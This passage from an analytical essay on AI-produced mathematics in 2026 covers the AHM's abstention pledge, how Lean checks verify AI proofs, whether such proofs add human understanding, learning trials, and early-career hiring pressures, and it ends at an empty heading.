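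Chu does not deny that AI models can do frontier research without human help, but asks who owns such a technology and how much of the understanding will reach mathematicians. Chu adds that the profession has no established way to reward people for digesting others' work. The Simons programme could start to provide one, but it would depend partly on the companies whose results people have to digest. Chu's advice is to "protest, organize, and hold the line".

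Anthropic's response therefore resembles OpenAI's. The company contributes to a fund for evaluating AI-produced mathematics, and one of its employees announces some of the mathematics that is hardest to evaluate.

### Objections to the AHM in particular

Some objections to the AHM's choices do not apply to the medallists. One is that it spoke for mathematicians in general when it wrote in its October statement that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The association had 808 members the next day, a small part of the profession, and Wu had repeatedly asked a model to do some of this work. The AHM could more safely have said that mathematicians did not ask OpenAI to publish it in this way.

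The statement also uses the Advisory Group's advice to support its condemnation of OpenAI, while urging mathematicians to stop working with the company. The group exists because several mathematicians agreed to talk to OpenAI. If everybody had refused, as the AHM recommends, there would have been no advice to quote, and perhaps no shepherds three weeks later. The AHM can reply that its members could have published the same demands without being asked. But a company is more likely to adopt detailed instructions it asked for than instructions from an association whose members refuse to deal with it.

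The first commitment also does not distinguish between kinds of work, so members may not help a company make its models safer, just as they may not help advertise them. Duminil-Copin, who shares many of the AHM's worries, points out that mathematicians have a role to play in AI safety research, and Jacob Tsimerman said he joined OpenAI to do such work. Members can still study safety at a university, but some of the research requires access to the most capable models, which the companies hold. The AHM's argument from complicity is weakest here, because someone who believes the industry threatens society may do more good by reducing the danger than by keeping away from it. An exception for safety work would meet this objection, but companies could then describe almost any job as safety work.

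The pledge could also strain relations between colleagues. Gowers, writing about the medallists' declaration five days after the AHM introduced itself, worried that the mathematical community might become "bitterly divided". A public list of people who have renounced AI companies could make that more likely, even if the association criticises nobody who is missing from it. Gowers disclosed his own dealings with OpenAI in the hope, "perhaps naive[ly]", that readers would then judge what he wrote on its merits. He has contacts in its mathematics group, early access to some models and free use of others, and the company has never paid him.

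## Does AI-produced mathematics add to human understanding?

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that mathematics is about understanding. The AHM wants a science centred on understanding, and OpenAI concedes that people still have to turn its October manuscripts into understanding. They disagree about how much proofs from AI models contribute, partly because they use the word "understanding" for different things. An essay in Boston Review reports that "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten of one department's grant proposals this year. The essayist finds that people "retreat into poetry" when they try to define understanding without going in circles.

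Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true, follow its proof well enough to see why each step holds, and take ideas from the proof to use elsewhere. A proof may provide one of these without the others. In October, for example, OpenAI's model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a computer needs to decide whether a logical formula with n variables has a solution. The hypothesis says that for 3-SAT, a standard version of the problem, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of papers assumed this. Computer scientists now know that it is false, but 杨 (2026) points out in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that they still have a lot of research to do before they have the faster algorithms.

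In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics as many people say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison fits best if all that matters is whether theorems are true. A chess program wins without explaining its moves, and a computer-checked proof can similarly settle a conjecture without an explanation. But the proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, so a mathematician has more to work with than a chess player who sees only the winning move.

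### What a Lean check establishes

On 20 November Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. A day later the communities of volunteers and developers around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

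They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days before the announcement, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts:

1. Does the formal statement say what people mean by the theorem? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2.
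2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same output.
3. Does it prove that statement, or only one that looks like it? Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference, accepted it. So did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages, which makes it very unlikely that a bug in Lean let a false step through.

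Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated much of this on the university's servers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind the theorems and found no errors.

Anyone can run these checks without understanding the proof. The kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, but it does not distinguish the few steps that contain the new idea from the millions that are routine. After the checks, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but understood very little about why.

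A Lean check may not even confirm that the accompanying written proof is correct. If a model translates a paper into Lean, it can repair a gap or take another route without anyone noticing. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a student who studies the written proof cannot rely on the Lean version to guarantee its argument. Buzzard noted on 12 November that many of OpenAI's October results had not yet gone through the last two of his tests.

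A proof that people can read is not necessarily reliable. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, which mathematicians could trust but not read, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of a generalised form of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another specialist, Brian Conrad, had already spent months studying Masullo's manuscript. Readers using AI models found problems in it in about eight hours, according to an update by Vakil that Torres quotes.

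### The quality of the October manuscripts

OpenAI supplied written proofs with its October release, so readers could at least try to follow them. In reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton said after a cursory glance that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality", and he expected that checking and digesting them would take months.

In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Huiberts (2026) judges OpenAI's results by the ordinary standards of the profession. Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem takes on a duty to explain it. At a minimum, authors should show which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. If an important idea was poorly explained the first time, they should explain it better. Journals send papers back when authors neglect this. Huiberts accuses OpenAI of omitting proper attribution, splitting 372 results over 719 PDFs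 and publishing "retraction-worthy errors".

The complaint about attribution is the most serious for readers who want to learn something. They use citations to find where an idea came from and where it is explained more fully. Without a citation, a specialist may recognise a familiar trick, but other readers may think it is new. The complaint about splitting is weaker, since 719 files for 372 results is fewer than two files per result, and human authors often need two papers for a hard theorem.

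The errors are hard to count. OpenAI withdrew three proofs in the first four days, which is very few for a collection of this size, but four days was far too short for people to read most of it. Unless specialists check a random sample, the number of withdrawals reflects where readers looked as much as how often the model was wrong.

When OpenAI published the manuscripts, it conceded part of the criticism in advance by promising better citations and exposition in future releases. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning, but only ten. Even the mathematicians advising the company described the release as "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin.

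### What experts found in them

Several specialists thought that some of the AI-produced proofs contained good ideas despite being badly written. The strongest example is the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens wrote in the Proofs and Prompts collection that he had thought it "complete science fiction".

By 19 October, number theorists had worked out much of the argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who says that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker one. The model had found hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of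 well-known ideas".

The proof drew partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered, which probably helps explain why experts could understand it in under two weeks. They already knew the techniques and had to learn only how the model had combined them. The manuscript was also unusually readable because a person had edited it. The case is therefore good evidence that people can learn from an AI proof, but it gives little reason to expect that they will learn as quickly from the other 371 families.

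Roman Sauer had a similar surprise with his own work. A favourite trick of his is to replace a manifold (a smooth space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory that consists of many thin leaves and keeps track of volumes rather than smooth shapes. He had used the trick with Sabine Braun in a paper on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended the result. He found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he considered as far apart as two problems could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and concluded that mathematicians should "radically expand" their view of what they do.

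Sauer wrote this straight after the release, so it is a first reaction, not a considered review. Still, he seems to have learned something he could use, which is that his trick works where he had not thought of trying it. He also found the papers there, which suggests that OpenAI's attribution was patchy rather than absent.

AI-produced mathematics can also correct mistaken beliefs. Quanta Magazine describes an object found by AI whose existence contradicts an influential 1996 paper. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, and its conclusion may have discouraged them from looking for such an object. Engel, an expert quoted in the article, said that without AI, "Maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer". He expects colleagues to generalise the construction into a "little bit of a zoo".

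The Navier–Stokes proof is the best-known example on the other side. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that, two weeks after OpenAI announced the proof, mathematicians told NPR it was not teaching them much. This may be partly because the strategy had come from two mathematicians in Madrid, so specialists already knew it. The rest was an extremely delicate calculation, and a calculation can be correct without suggesting anything to try next. The "so far" in the headline is fair, though, because two weeks is a short time to study a difficult proof.

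Tao tried to speed the process up for another result. The October release included an argument that rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros, very close to the point 1, of certain functions related to the zeta function. They had obstructed number theorists for decades. On 19 October Tao posted a sketch of how to rule them out, and the next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao 2026), he invited readers to explore the arguments with AI.

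The challenge tests new arguments on an older problem. There are exactly nine negative discriminants, from −3 to −163, for which the corresponding number system has unique factorisation, as the whole numbers do. For a long time nobody could rule out a tenth, whose existence would have been closely tied to a Siegel zero. Mathematicians now know there is no tenth, so they can try a new argument on this question and see how much it proves and where its strength comes from. Tao presented the exercise as a way for AI to enhance human understanding rather than substitute for it.

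### Repairing the manuscripts

Nellore, Schmitt and two other mathematicians (2026) announced a public repository where people could improve OpenAI's October papers by rewriting them. Their announcement, *oai-math-revised*, was a guest post that Tao published on 24 October. They said that the papers can be hard to understand and that their citations can be incomplete. They invited everyone from students to professors and enthusiasts to contribute, and asked for volunteers to review the revisions in particular fields.

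Torres (2026), in *Simons Foundation AI math initiative, authorship disclosure norms, EditorCheck peer review audit*, describes the project as quality control for results that have no formal peer review. The project could do more than a referee usually does, because its volunteers have to explain a step themselves rather than ask the author to explain it. Someone who rewrites a proof until a student can follow it will generally come to understand it.

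But by Huiberts's standard, OpenAI is responsible for supplying the missing citations and explanations, because it chose to publish. If volunteers supply them for free, the company has less reason to do so next time, and it may be able to train its next model on the corrected versions. The Simons Foundation's programme could pay for some of the work.

On the other hand, a number theorist who needs one of the theorems is better off with a readable proof, no matter who else benefits from it. Leaving a bad manuscript as it is hurts its readers more than its publisher. The objection to unpaid work is therefore a better reason to pay the volunteers than to stop them.

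AHM members would have to be careful about contributing to the repository. OpenAI does not own it, so contributing looks more like publishing a correction than working with the company. The members' commitment to publish only their own writing is a bigger obstacle, because a member who fixes the citations and tidies a few paragraphs is helping to publish a text that a model mostly wrote. To keep the pledge, they would probably have to write their own account of the proof, which takes longer but is a better way to learn it.

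Students at the California Institute of Technology came to a similar idea after their plan for a "Mathathon" met opposition. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, they wanted 100 teams to use AI to work on open problems for 40 hours. Anthropic agreed to give them $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI matched it. Tasmin Chu then drafted an open letter against the event, and several thousand people signed it. Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov got the two sides talking, and Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results instead.

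The organisers agreed and began to list existing proofs that are long and hard to read, including one from 1963 that fills more than 250 pages. Under the new plan, some teams would spend two months after the event revising their results with mentors. Both AI companies had dropped out by then, and a trading firm and a nonprofit led by Tao replaced them. In this case, the critics objected only to using AI to collect solutions, and they accepted it once the purpose was to make known mathematics easier to understand.

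### The later proofs

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, from 18 October, gives specialists something definite to study. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst one. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model's proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. 杨 reports that the proof depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. If analysts can see why that equation helps, they may be able to build others like it.

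OpenAI asked Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to lead the effort to check and explain its model's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi had formulated the hypothesis with Francis Zane, so they are among the people best placed to say which ideas in the disproof they had missed.

The results of 20 November make it possible to compare proofs at different stages. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three, starting with the most "digested":

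| Result | Who produced it | What people could read that day |
|---|---|---|
| Euler equations blow up without an outside force | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy AI assistance | A human-readable proof, with a Lean version |
| Navier–Stokes equations blow up without an outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy AI usage | A paper whose strategy is broadly clear but which still needs proper writing, with a Lean version |
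| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with an internal AI model | Lean code only |

The Navier–Stokes result covers the case that OpenAI's September proof left out. Its plan is easy to describe. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Specialists already thought this approach might work, and the proof confirms that it does.

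The Riemann proof is at the opposite extreme, yet its central idea is not completely hidden. It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis in which finite number systems replace the ordinary integers. To bound the number N of solutions of an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes at every solution, and vanishes there to a high order m. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when each one counts as often as its order, so

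mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

A large m makes the bound sharp. Mathematicians usually detect the order of a zero by differentiating, but nobody knows a useful way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of "theta lifts", which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link imitates one more order of vanishing. For a problem about primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X links, which astonished Alpöge.

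A number theorist can learn something from that description without reading any of the code. People can evidently learn the ideas in a proof before they can follow the proof itself, which weakens the claim that a proof nobody can follow teaches nothing. But a person had to pick out the idea, and Alpöge admits he has not mastered much of the mathematics around it. Tao thought it an advantage that there was at least a human author to ask.

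People quickly made progress on the rest, using AI. Within two days Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two further estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Readers can therefore see what has to be true for the argument to work, but they still have to rely on the Lean code to establish that it is true.

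On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. The shorter proof is easier to study, but the edition they made for people to read is about four times as long because it includes explanations. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

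### Whether AI help weakens learning

Good explanations are of little use if people lose the skill to follow them. The AHM believes that mathematicians build expertise by writing and thinking carefully, and that they would lose some of it if models did that work. Researchers have tested a version of this claim in schools.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes. Another could use a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had a tutoring version that gave hints instead of full answers. Teachers had supplied this version with the correct solutions and common mistakes.

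The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. The most likely explanation is that many pupils asked the ordinary chatbot for answers and copied them instead of working through the problems themselves.

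Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023 that often got the problems wrong. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, which reduces one source of harm but makes copying more tempting, because the answers are nearly always right.

A 2026 trial is closer to professional work, although it concerns programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one, and were not significantly faster at the tasks. Participants who asked the assistant about concepts tended to do better in the quiz than those who had it write the code.

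These results apply best to doctoral students, who also have to learn techniques that a model could carry out for them, and less well to established researchers. Pupils in the Turkish trial had to learn a known method in one lesson, whereas an established mathematician already has the basic skills, may spend a year on a problem, and has to defend the result to colleagues. Neither trial measured whether experts' skills fade after years of delegating work to AI, which is what a professor deciding whether to join the AI-free caucus would most want to know.

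The trials also support rules for using AI more than they support avoiding it completely, since pupils with the tutor lost nothing. A group of symplectic geometers has proposed such rules for doctoral students and their supervisors. As Torres summarises them, researchers should decide which questions matter and verify every AI-generated result themselves. These rules are sensible but may not be enough, because a student who checks an AI-generated proof could still miss the practice of finding one.

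### What would settle the question

The best evidence that AI-produced mathematics adds to human understanding would be people applying ideas from AI proofs to problems that AI had not been used on. Citations alone would not show this, because an author can cite a theorem without reading its proof.

There are some early signs of reuse, but AI did much of the work in them. Thorner (2026), *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, builds on recent work on Artin's primitive root conjecture, which had excluded zeros with a real part above 1 − 10⁻⁶ for a particular family of functions. Thorner used the same strategy to exclude zeros with a real part above 1 − 1/6000 for the zeta function of every number field. The zero-free strip is about 167 times as wide, and the result covers many more number systems. The strategy clearly transfers, but an AI system called AxiomProver generated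 the proofs, so the paper is weak evidence that a person could now apply the strategy unaided.

Alpöge recognised OpenAI's argument about Siegel zeros as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, and his proof of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks later depended on finding a substitute for multiplicity. It is unclear how much he owed to OpenAI's argument, since he was also developing his own ideas, and Claude was far ahead of him by the end. But he understood the model's proof well enough to see what kind of argument it was and what it lacked.

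A fairer test would compare AI proofs with human ones of similar importance. Two suitable proofs in harmonic analysis are Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl's 2025 proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and OpenAI's proof of local smoothing. In a few years, somebody could count the papers that apply each proof's method to a different problem, and ask their authors whether they found the connection themselves. If analysts had learned much less from OpenAI's proof, the AHM's worry would look well founded. Wang and Zahl's proof would still have one advantage, because analysts had more than a year to study it before OpenAI's models settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension.

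## What abstaining does for academic careers

A doctoral student who gives up AI models may learn more mathematics than a rival and still lose a job because the rival published more. The AHM wants to protect mathematicians as well as mathematics, so it matters whether the pledge harms its members' careers. The risk is greatest for members of the AI-free caucus who do not yet have a permanent post. Other members lose little more than the time it takes to write up their proofs themselves.

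### The survey of early-career mathematicians

In September 2026 three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked their department's graduate students about AI and wrote the department an open letter about the answers. They then ran a wider survey, which they describe in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). The online form was open from 17 September to 8 October. They asked colleagues at other universities to share it with their departments, and it also spread through group chats from conferences and workshops.

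The survey received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students, and the rest were postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after the doctorate. Most worked in the United States, and most named pure mathematics as their main area.

Of the 266 respondents who said whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, 69.9% (about 186) said less likely. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 76.3% expected AI to make it harder to get an academic post.

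Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, went too far in taking the 69.9% as a sign of a dying field. The question was only about the direction of the change, so a student whose chance of staying had slipped from 90% to 85% gave the same answer as one who had decided to leave. People also often stay in jobs they have thought about quitting.

Respondents explained some of the worry in their written answers. One feared that a university would rather buy a professor AI tokens than hire a postdoc at twenty times the price. Another thought it equally plausible that AI would increase demand for mathematicians, because somebody has to keep up with what it produces. A third worried less about getting a permanent post than about what there would be to do in it five or ten years later.

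Most respondents already used AI. 227 respondents said which tasks they used it for, and most of those who skipped the question used AI very little. Among the 181 who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% paid at least part of it themselves. Departments or universities helped 23%, supervisors or research groups helped 20%, and 12% had free access from an AI company. Many students therefore now spend their own money, as well as time, to keep up with their peers.

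They disagreed about how AI had affected their research. One wrote that it had "increased my research productivity significantly". Another had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and called them "good for my CV, but I am not proud of them". A third found that skipping the struggle with a difficult argument made the next one harder, and felt that the habit "is making me stupider".

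Two respondents who abstain described their position. A doctoral student avoided AI to develop as a mathematician, but noticed that "many other students use AI and have more publications than myself" and doubted that colleagues were honest about their own use. Another respondent had tried a model on one lemma, received a faulty proof and given up on it, but expected to suffer anyway, because people now assume that anyone who can't show otherwise uses AI. The AHM's public list might help, since a square beside a name at least puts the claim on record.

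When Brandenberger and colleagues asked about the future of the field, respondents with very different opinions of AI shared worries about its effects outside mathematics, the strain on reviewers and unequal access to computing power. Brandenberger and colleagues also asked whether respondents would still want the career if their main creative task became "proof digestion", or explaining a proof until the community understands it. One respondent could not imagine anyone paying for this on a large scale, and thought the idea came mostly from people with tenure. A more hopeful respondent expected new results to lose their value, and thought this would improve teaching and end the pressure to publish constantly.

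The authors call the survey an "informal temperature check" and warn that their own opinions may have affected both the questions and the choice of whom to contact. Nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI's October release, which may have changed many minds. Nobody knows how many people saw the form without answering, and worried students had more reason to answer than contented ones. The 69.9% is therefore a poor estimate for the whole profession. Still, at least 186 young mathematicians felt less likely to stay, and a group that large is hard to dismiss.

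### Jobs, budgets and the flood of papers

Universities are still hiring mathematicians. UCLA's *Tenure Track Assistant Professor in Mathematics 2027-28* (2026), a November advertisement, invites applications for a post that can become permanent. But one advertisement doesn't show how many posts there are overall, and even a clear fall in that number would not be enough to show that AI was the cause.

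In *Job market update, fall 2026*, Deal (2026) counted the professor-track jobs posted on the main linguistics mailing list between 1 July and 15 November. It was the third-worst start to an academic year on record, better than only 2020 and, slightly, 2025. But the decline has lasted ten years, mainly in North America and Britain, so it began long before language models could do research. If mathematics posts fell by a similar amount, the same long-running causes might be responsible.

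Politics can also damage academic careers. In the summer of 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American mathematics, suspended grants at UCLA, including money for its mathematics institute, until a court ordered it to restore them. This was a year before Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture. A department that lost money this way might cancel a post and later blame AI. Several survey respondents feared that administrators would use AI as an excuse for cuts.

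There are also reasons to expect many posts to survive. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch point out that donors have endowed a noticeable share of mathematics positions, and that universities generally cannot spend this money on anything else. Students have had excellent lectures online for years and still attend classes in person. These arguments concern the number of posts, so a caucus member cannot tell from them who will get one.

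The growth in the number of papers is easier to trace to AI. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, examined monthly submissions to arXiv, the free online archive where mathematicians post papers, usually before a journal has accepted them. Submissions in combinatorics and metric geometry, the most affected fields, have almost doubled since 2025. Submissions in algebraic geometry have grown less, but recent months look like the start of the same rise.

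The rise in papers is steepest in areas where AI models had some of their early successes, including the disproof in May 2026 of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Budget cuts would not explain this, because they would leave fewer people to write papers and would not affect combinatorics in particular. A frightening job market might push candidates to post more papers, but in every field. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, does not know how many of the extra papers are careless and how many are good work done faster, but argues that referees will be unable to cope either way.

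Journal submissions are different from arXiv postings, but editors have noticed the change too. In June, Scientific American reported that they were receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, said AI could be extremely useful, but that the benefit was "getting small compared to the huge mess around it".

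A young mathematician whose referee is slow may have to apply for jobs with papers still under review. AI makes a long list of papers less informative. If most candidates in a field can use it to double their output, a committee learns less from eight papers than it used to learn from four, and a candidate who still has four looks idle.

### Whether AI users get ahead

The largest figures come from outside mathematics. Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a study in Nature, and used a language model to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists whose work relied on AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those whose work did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

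These numbers are a poor guide for someone deciding whether to join the caucus. The papers come from the natural sciences, where AI has mostly meant using machine learning to analyse data, and many are older than ChatGPT. A biologist who trains a program to sort images of cells is doing something quite different from a mathematician who asks Claude for a proof.

The comparison does not establish cause and effect either. Scientists in large, well-funded laboratories probably find it easier to adopt AI, and they would publish more than others even without it. Ambitious people may also adopt new tools sooner. Some of the advantage may well come from AI, but nobody can tell from these figures what would happen to a particular scientist who started or stopped using it.

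The evidence in mathematics is mostly personal reports, like those of Idrissi and dynomight, but it points the same way. A hiring committee that counted papers would see six from a candidate with the 50% gain that dynomight estimates, and four from an equally able rival without it.

Speed also protects people from losing a result to somebody else. Anderson (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that attacking another mathematician's open problem now takes little more than pasting the statement into an AI, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. Survey respondents had seen this happen. One research group showed unfinished work to a visiting graduate student, who later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. The group had deliberately used little AI on that problem.

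Abstaining probably increases the risk of being scooped, since a person who takes a year to prove a result gives others a year to prove it first. Some respondents had stopped talking about their work or had avoided well-known conjectures. A student who stops talking about their work also misses the conversations through which young mathematicians become known.

Mathematicians who use AI also risk having other users publish a result before them. Harlev used AI to solve an important problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with a supervisor looking for the clearest version of the proof, and grew anxious that somebody else would publish first. Anyone who cared only about being hired would have posted the rough version immediately.

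Working with AI could also harm a career if committees ask candidates about papers that a model largely produced and the candidates cannot answer. The trials with school pupils and programmers make this plausible, though they did not study job interviews. The *Leiden Declaration*, however, warns that institutions could come to reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would put abstainers at a disadvantage even when their mathematics was as good.

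### Two candidates and one job

An invented example shows how a hiring committee's habits can push people to use AI when they would rather not. Ana and Ben are equally able and competing for one post. Each can finish four papers by the deadline without AI, or eight with it. The post is worth 10 points to either of them, and whoever uses AI loses 2 points' worth of learning and enjoyment. The committee hires whoever has more papers and tosses a coin if they tie.

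If neither uses AI, Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of getting the job, so each gets 5 points on average. If only Ana uses it, she gets the job and ends up with 10 − 2 = 8 points, while Ben gets nothing. If both use it, each again has a 50% chance and ends up with 5 − 2 = 3 points on average.

| Who uses AI | Committee counts papers | Committee judges explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 5, Ben 5 |
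| Only Ana | Ana 8, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 7 |
| Only Ben | Ana 0, Ben 8 | Ana 7, Ben 1 |
| Both | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

Suppose the committee counts papers. Ana then does better by using AI whatever Ben does. She gets 8 points instead of 5 if he abstains, and 3 instead of 0 if he uses it. The same is true for Ben, so both use AI and get 3 points each, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if neither used it. The committee receives sixteen papers instead of eight and still has to choose between Ana and Ben by tossing a coin.

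Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Harlev applies the term to the real job market. At least one survey respondent seems to face it. This person would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up, and promised to "strictly abide by the norms" if the whole field agreed on some.

Now suppose the committee ignores the number of papers. It asks each candidate to explain their best paper at a blackboard and answer questions, and hires the one who understands their own paper better. Suppose also that relying on AI leaves a candidate with a weaker grasp of the work, so that a candidate who uses it beats one who abstains only 30% of the time. If only Ana uses AI, she now gets 3 − 2 = 1 point and Ben gets 7. Each is better off without AI whatever the other does, so both abstain and get 5 points each.

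Using AI is worthwhile if it raises a candidate's chance of getting the job by more than 20 percentage points, because the job is worth 10 points and using AI takes away 2. When employers count papers, using AI raises the chance by 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100% against an abstainer or from 0% to 50% against another user. When they hold a blackboard interview, it lowers the chance by 20 percentage points.

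That last figure is an assumption and could be wrong. A careful user might spend the time saved on studying the subject and beat an abstainer in 80% of interviews. AI would then raise the chance by 30 points, and both candidates would use it again. The committee would be hiring the person who understood more and would have no reason to complain, but changing the test would not have helped the caucus.

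The example also leaves out candidates who enjoy working with AI. They lose nothing by using it, so they face no dilemma. The points don't include any benefit to readers, who might be glad of sixteen papers but gain much less if nobody has time to referee them.

### What committees could reward

Judging how well candidates explain their work has a practical advantage over asking whether they used AI, because the committee does not need to know. Candidates who hide heavy use gain nothing by it if they cannot answer a question about their own lemma, and abstainers do not have to prove that they didn't use it.

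Interviewing applicants at a blackboard takes far more time than counting their papers. A department with several hundred applicants can interview only a few of them. If it draws up the shortlist by number of papers, Ben never gets an interview, and the incentive to produce more papers returns. The AHM's working group on hiring could do most good at that early stage, for example by proposing that applicants submit only their best two or three papers, with a short recorded explanation of each. A survey respondent made a similar suggestion, that journals refuse a paper unless its author also supplies a video lecture about it.

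Others have already made proposals that would affect caucus members very differently. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually", and would reward choosing the problem, making the decisive observation and creating concepts. If Ana gets a technical lemma from a model in an hour and Ben proves it by hand in a month, neither receives credit for it, but Ana has the rest of the month for work that does count. Ben might make a decisive observation while proving the lemma, but he could not rely on doing so.

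Harvard CMSA's summit report is much more favorable to people who work by hand. It recommends valuing the expertise that comes from independent proofs and meaningful partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. A student would keep some credit for a result that a model proved first. The mathematicians at the summit also wanted committees to accept new kinds of evidence, such as explanatory videos, and suggested that departments allow research statements that leave out future plans. They gave no reason for the last suggestion, but rivals who read a plan can now give its problems to a model.

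They also wanted to keep opportunities open for work that does not depend on AI, but their list of achievements that deserve credit includes new methods of using AI in mathematics, which caucus members cannot offer. They encouraged departments to set up internships with industry. The first commitment would require every AHM member to turn down internships and jobs at AI companies, which removes one alternative to a poor academic job market.

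Etingof and Gerovitch would give less weight to papers and more to talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work. They expect AI to end what they call the "ownership culture", in which mathematicians build careers on being first, and they say they respect colleagues who choose not to use AI. Their proposals would suit a caucus member who explains things well, but would disadvantage a shy one who could rely on written papers under the old system.

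Harlev thinks the matter is too urgent to wait for the profession to agree, and that each hiring committee should decide for itself which activities will stay valuable, state them in its advertisements for the current season, and then reward them. The drawback for candidates is that one department may look for explanation while the next still counts theorems. But candidates would at least know what each department wants. For one survey respondent, uncertainty about the criteria was the biggest source of stress.

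Some institutions are still consulting their members. On 4 December Scott Aaronson, who hosted Braverman's essay on his blog, advertised a survey about how FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, should change now that machines prove theorems better than people. Acceptance at these conferences counts heavily in hiring in the field. Anyone applying for jobs this winter built their publication record before any such change.

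### What would settle the question

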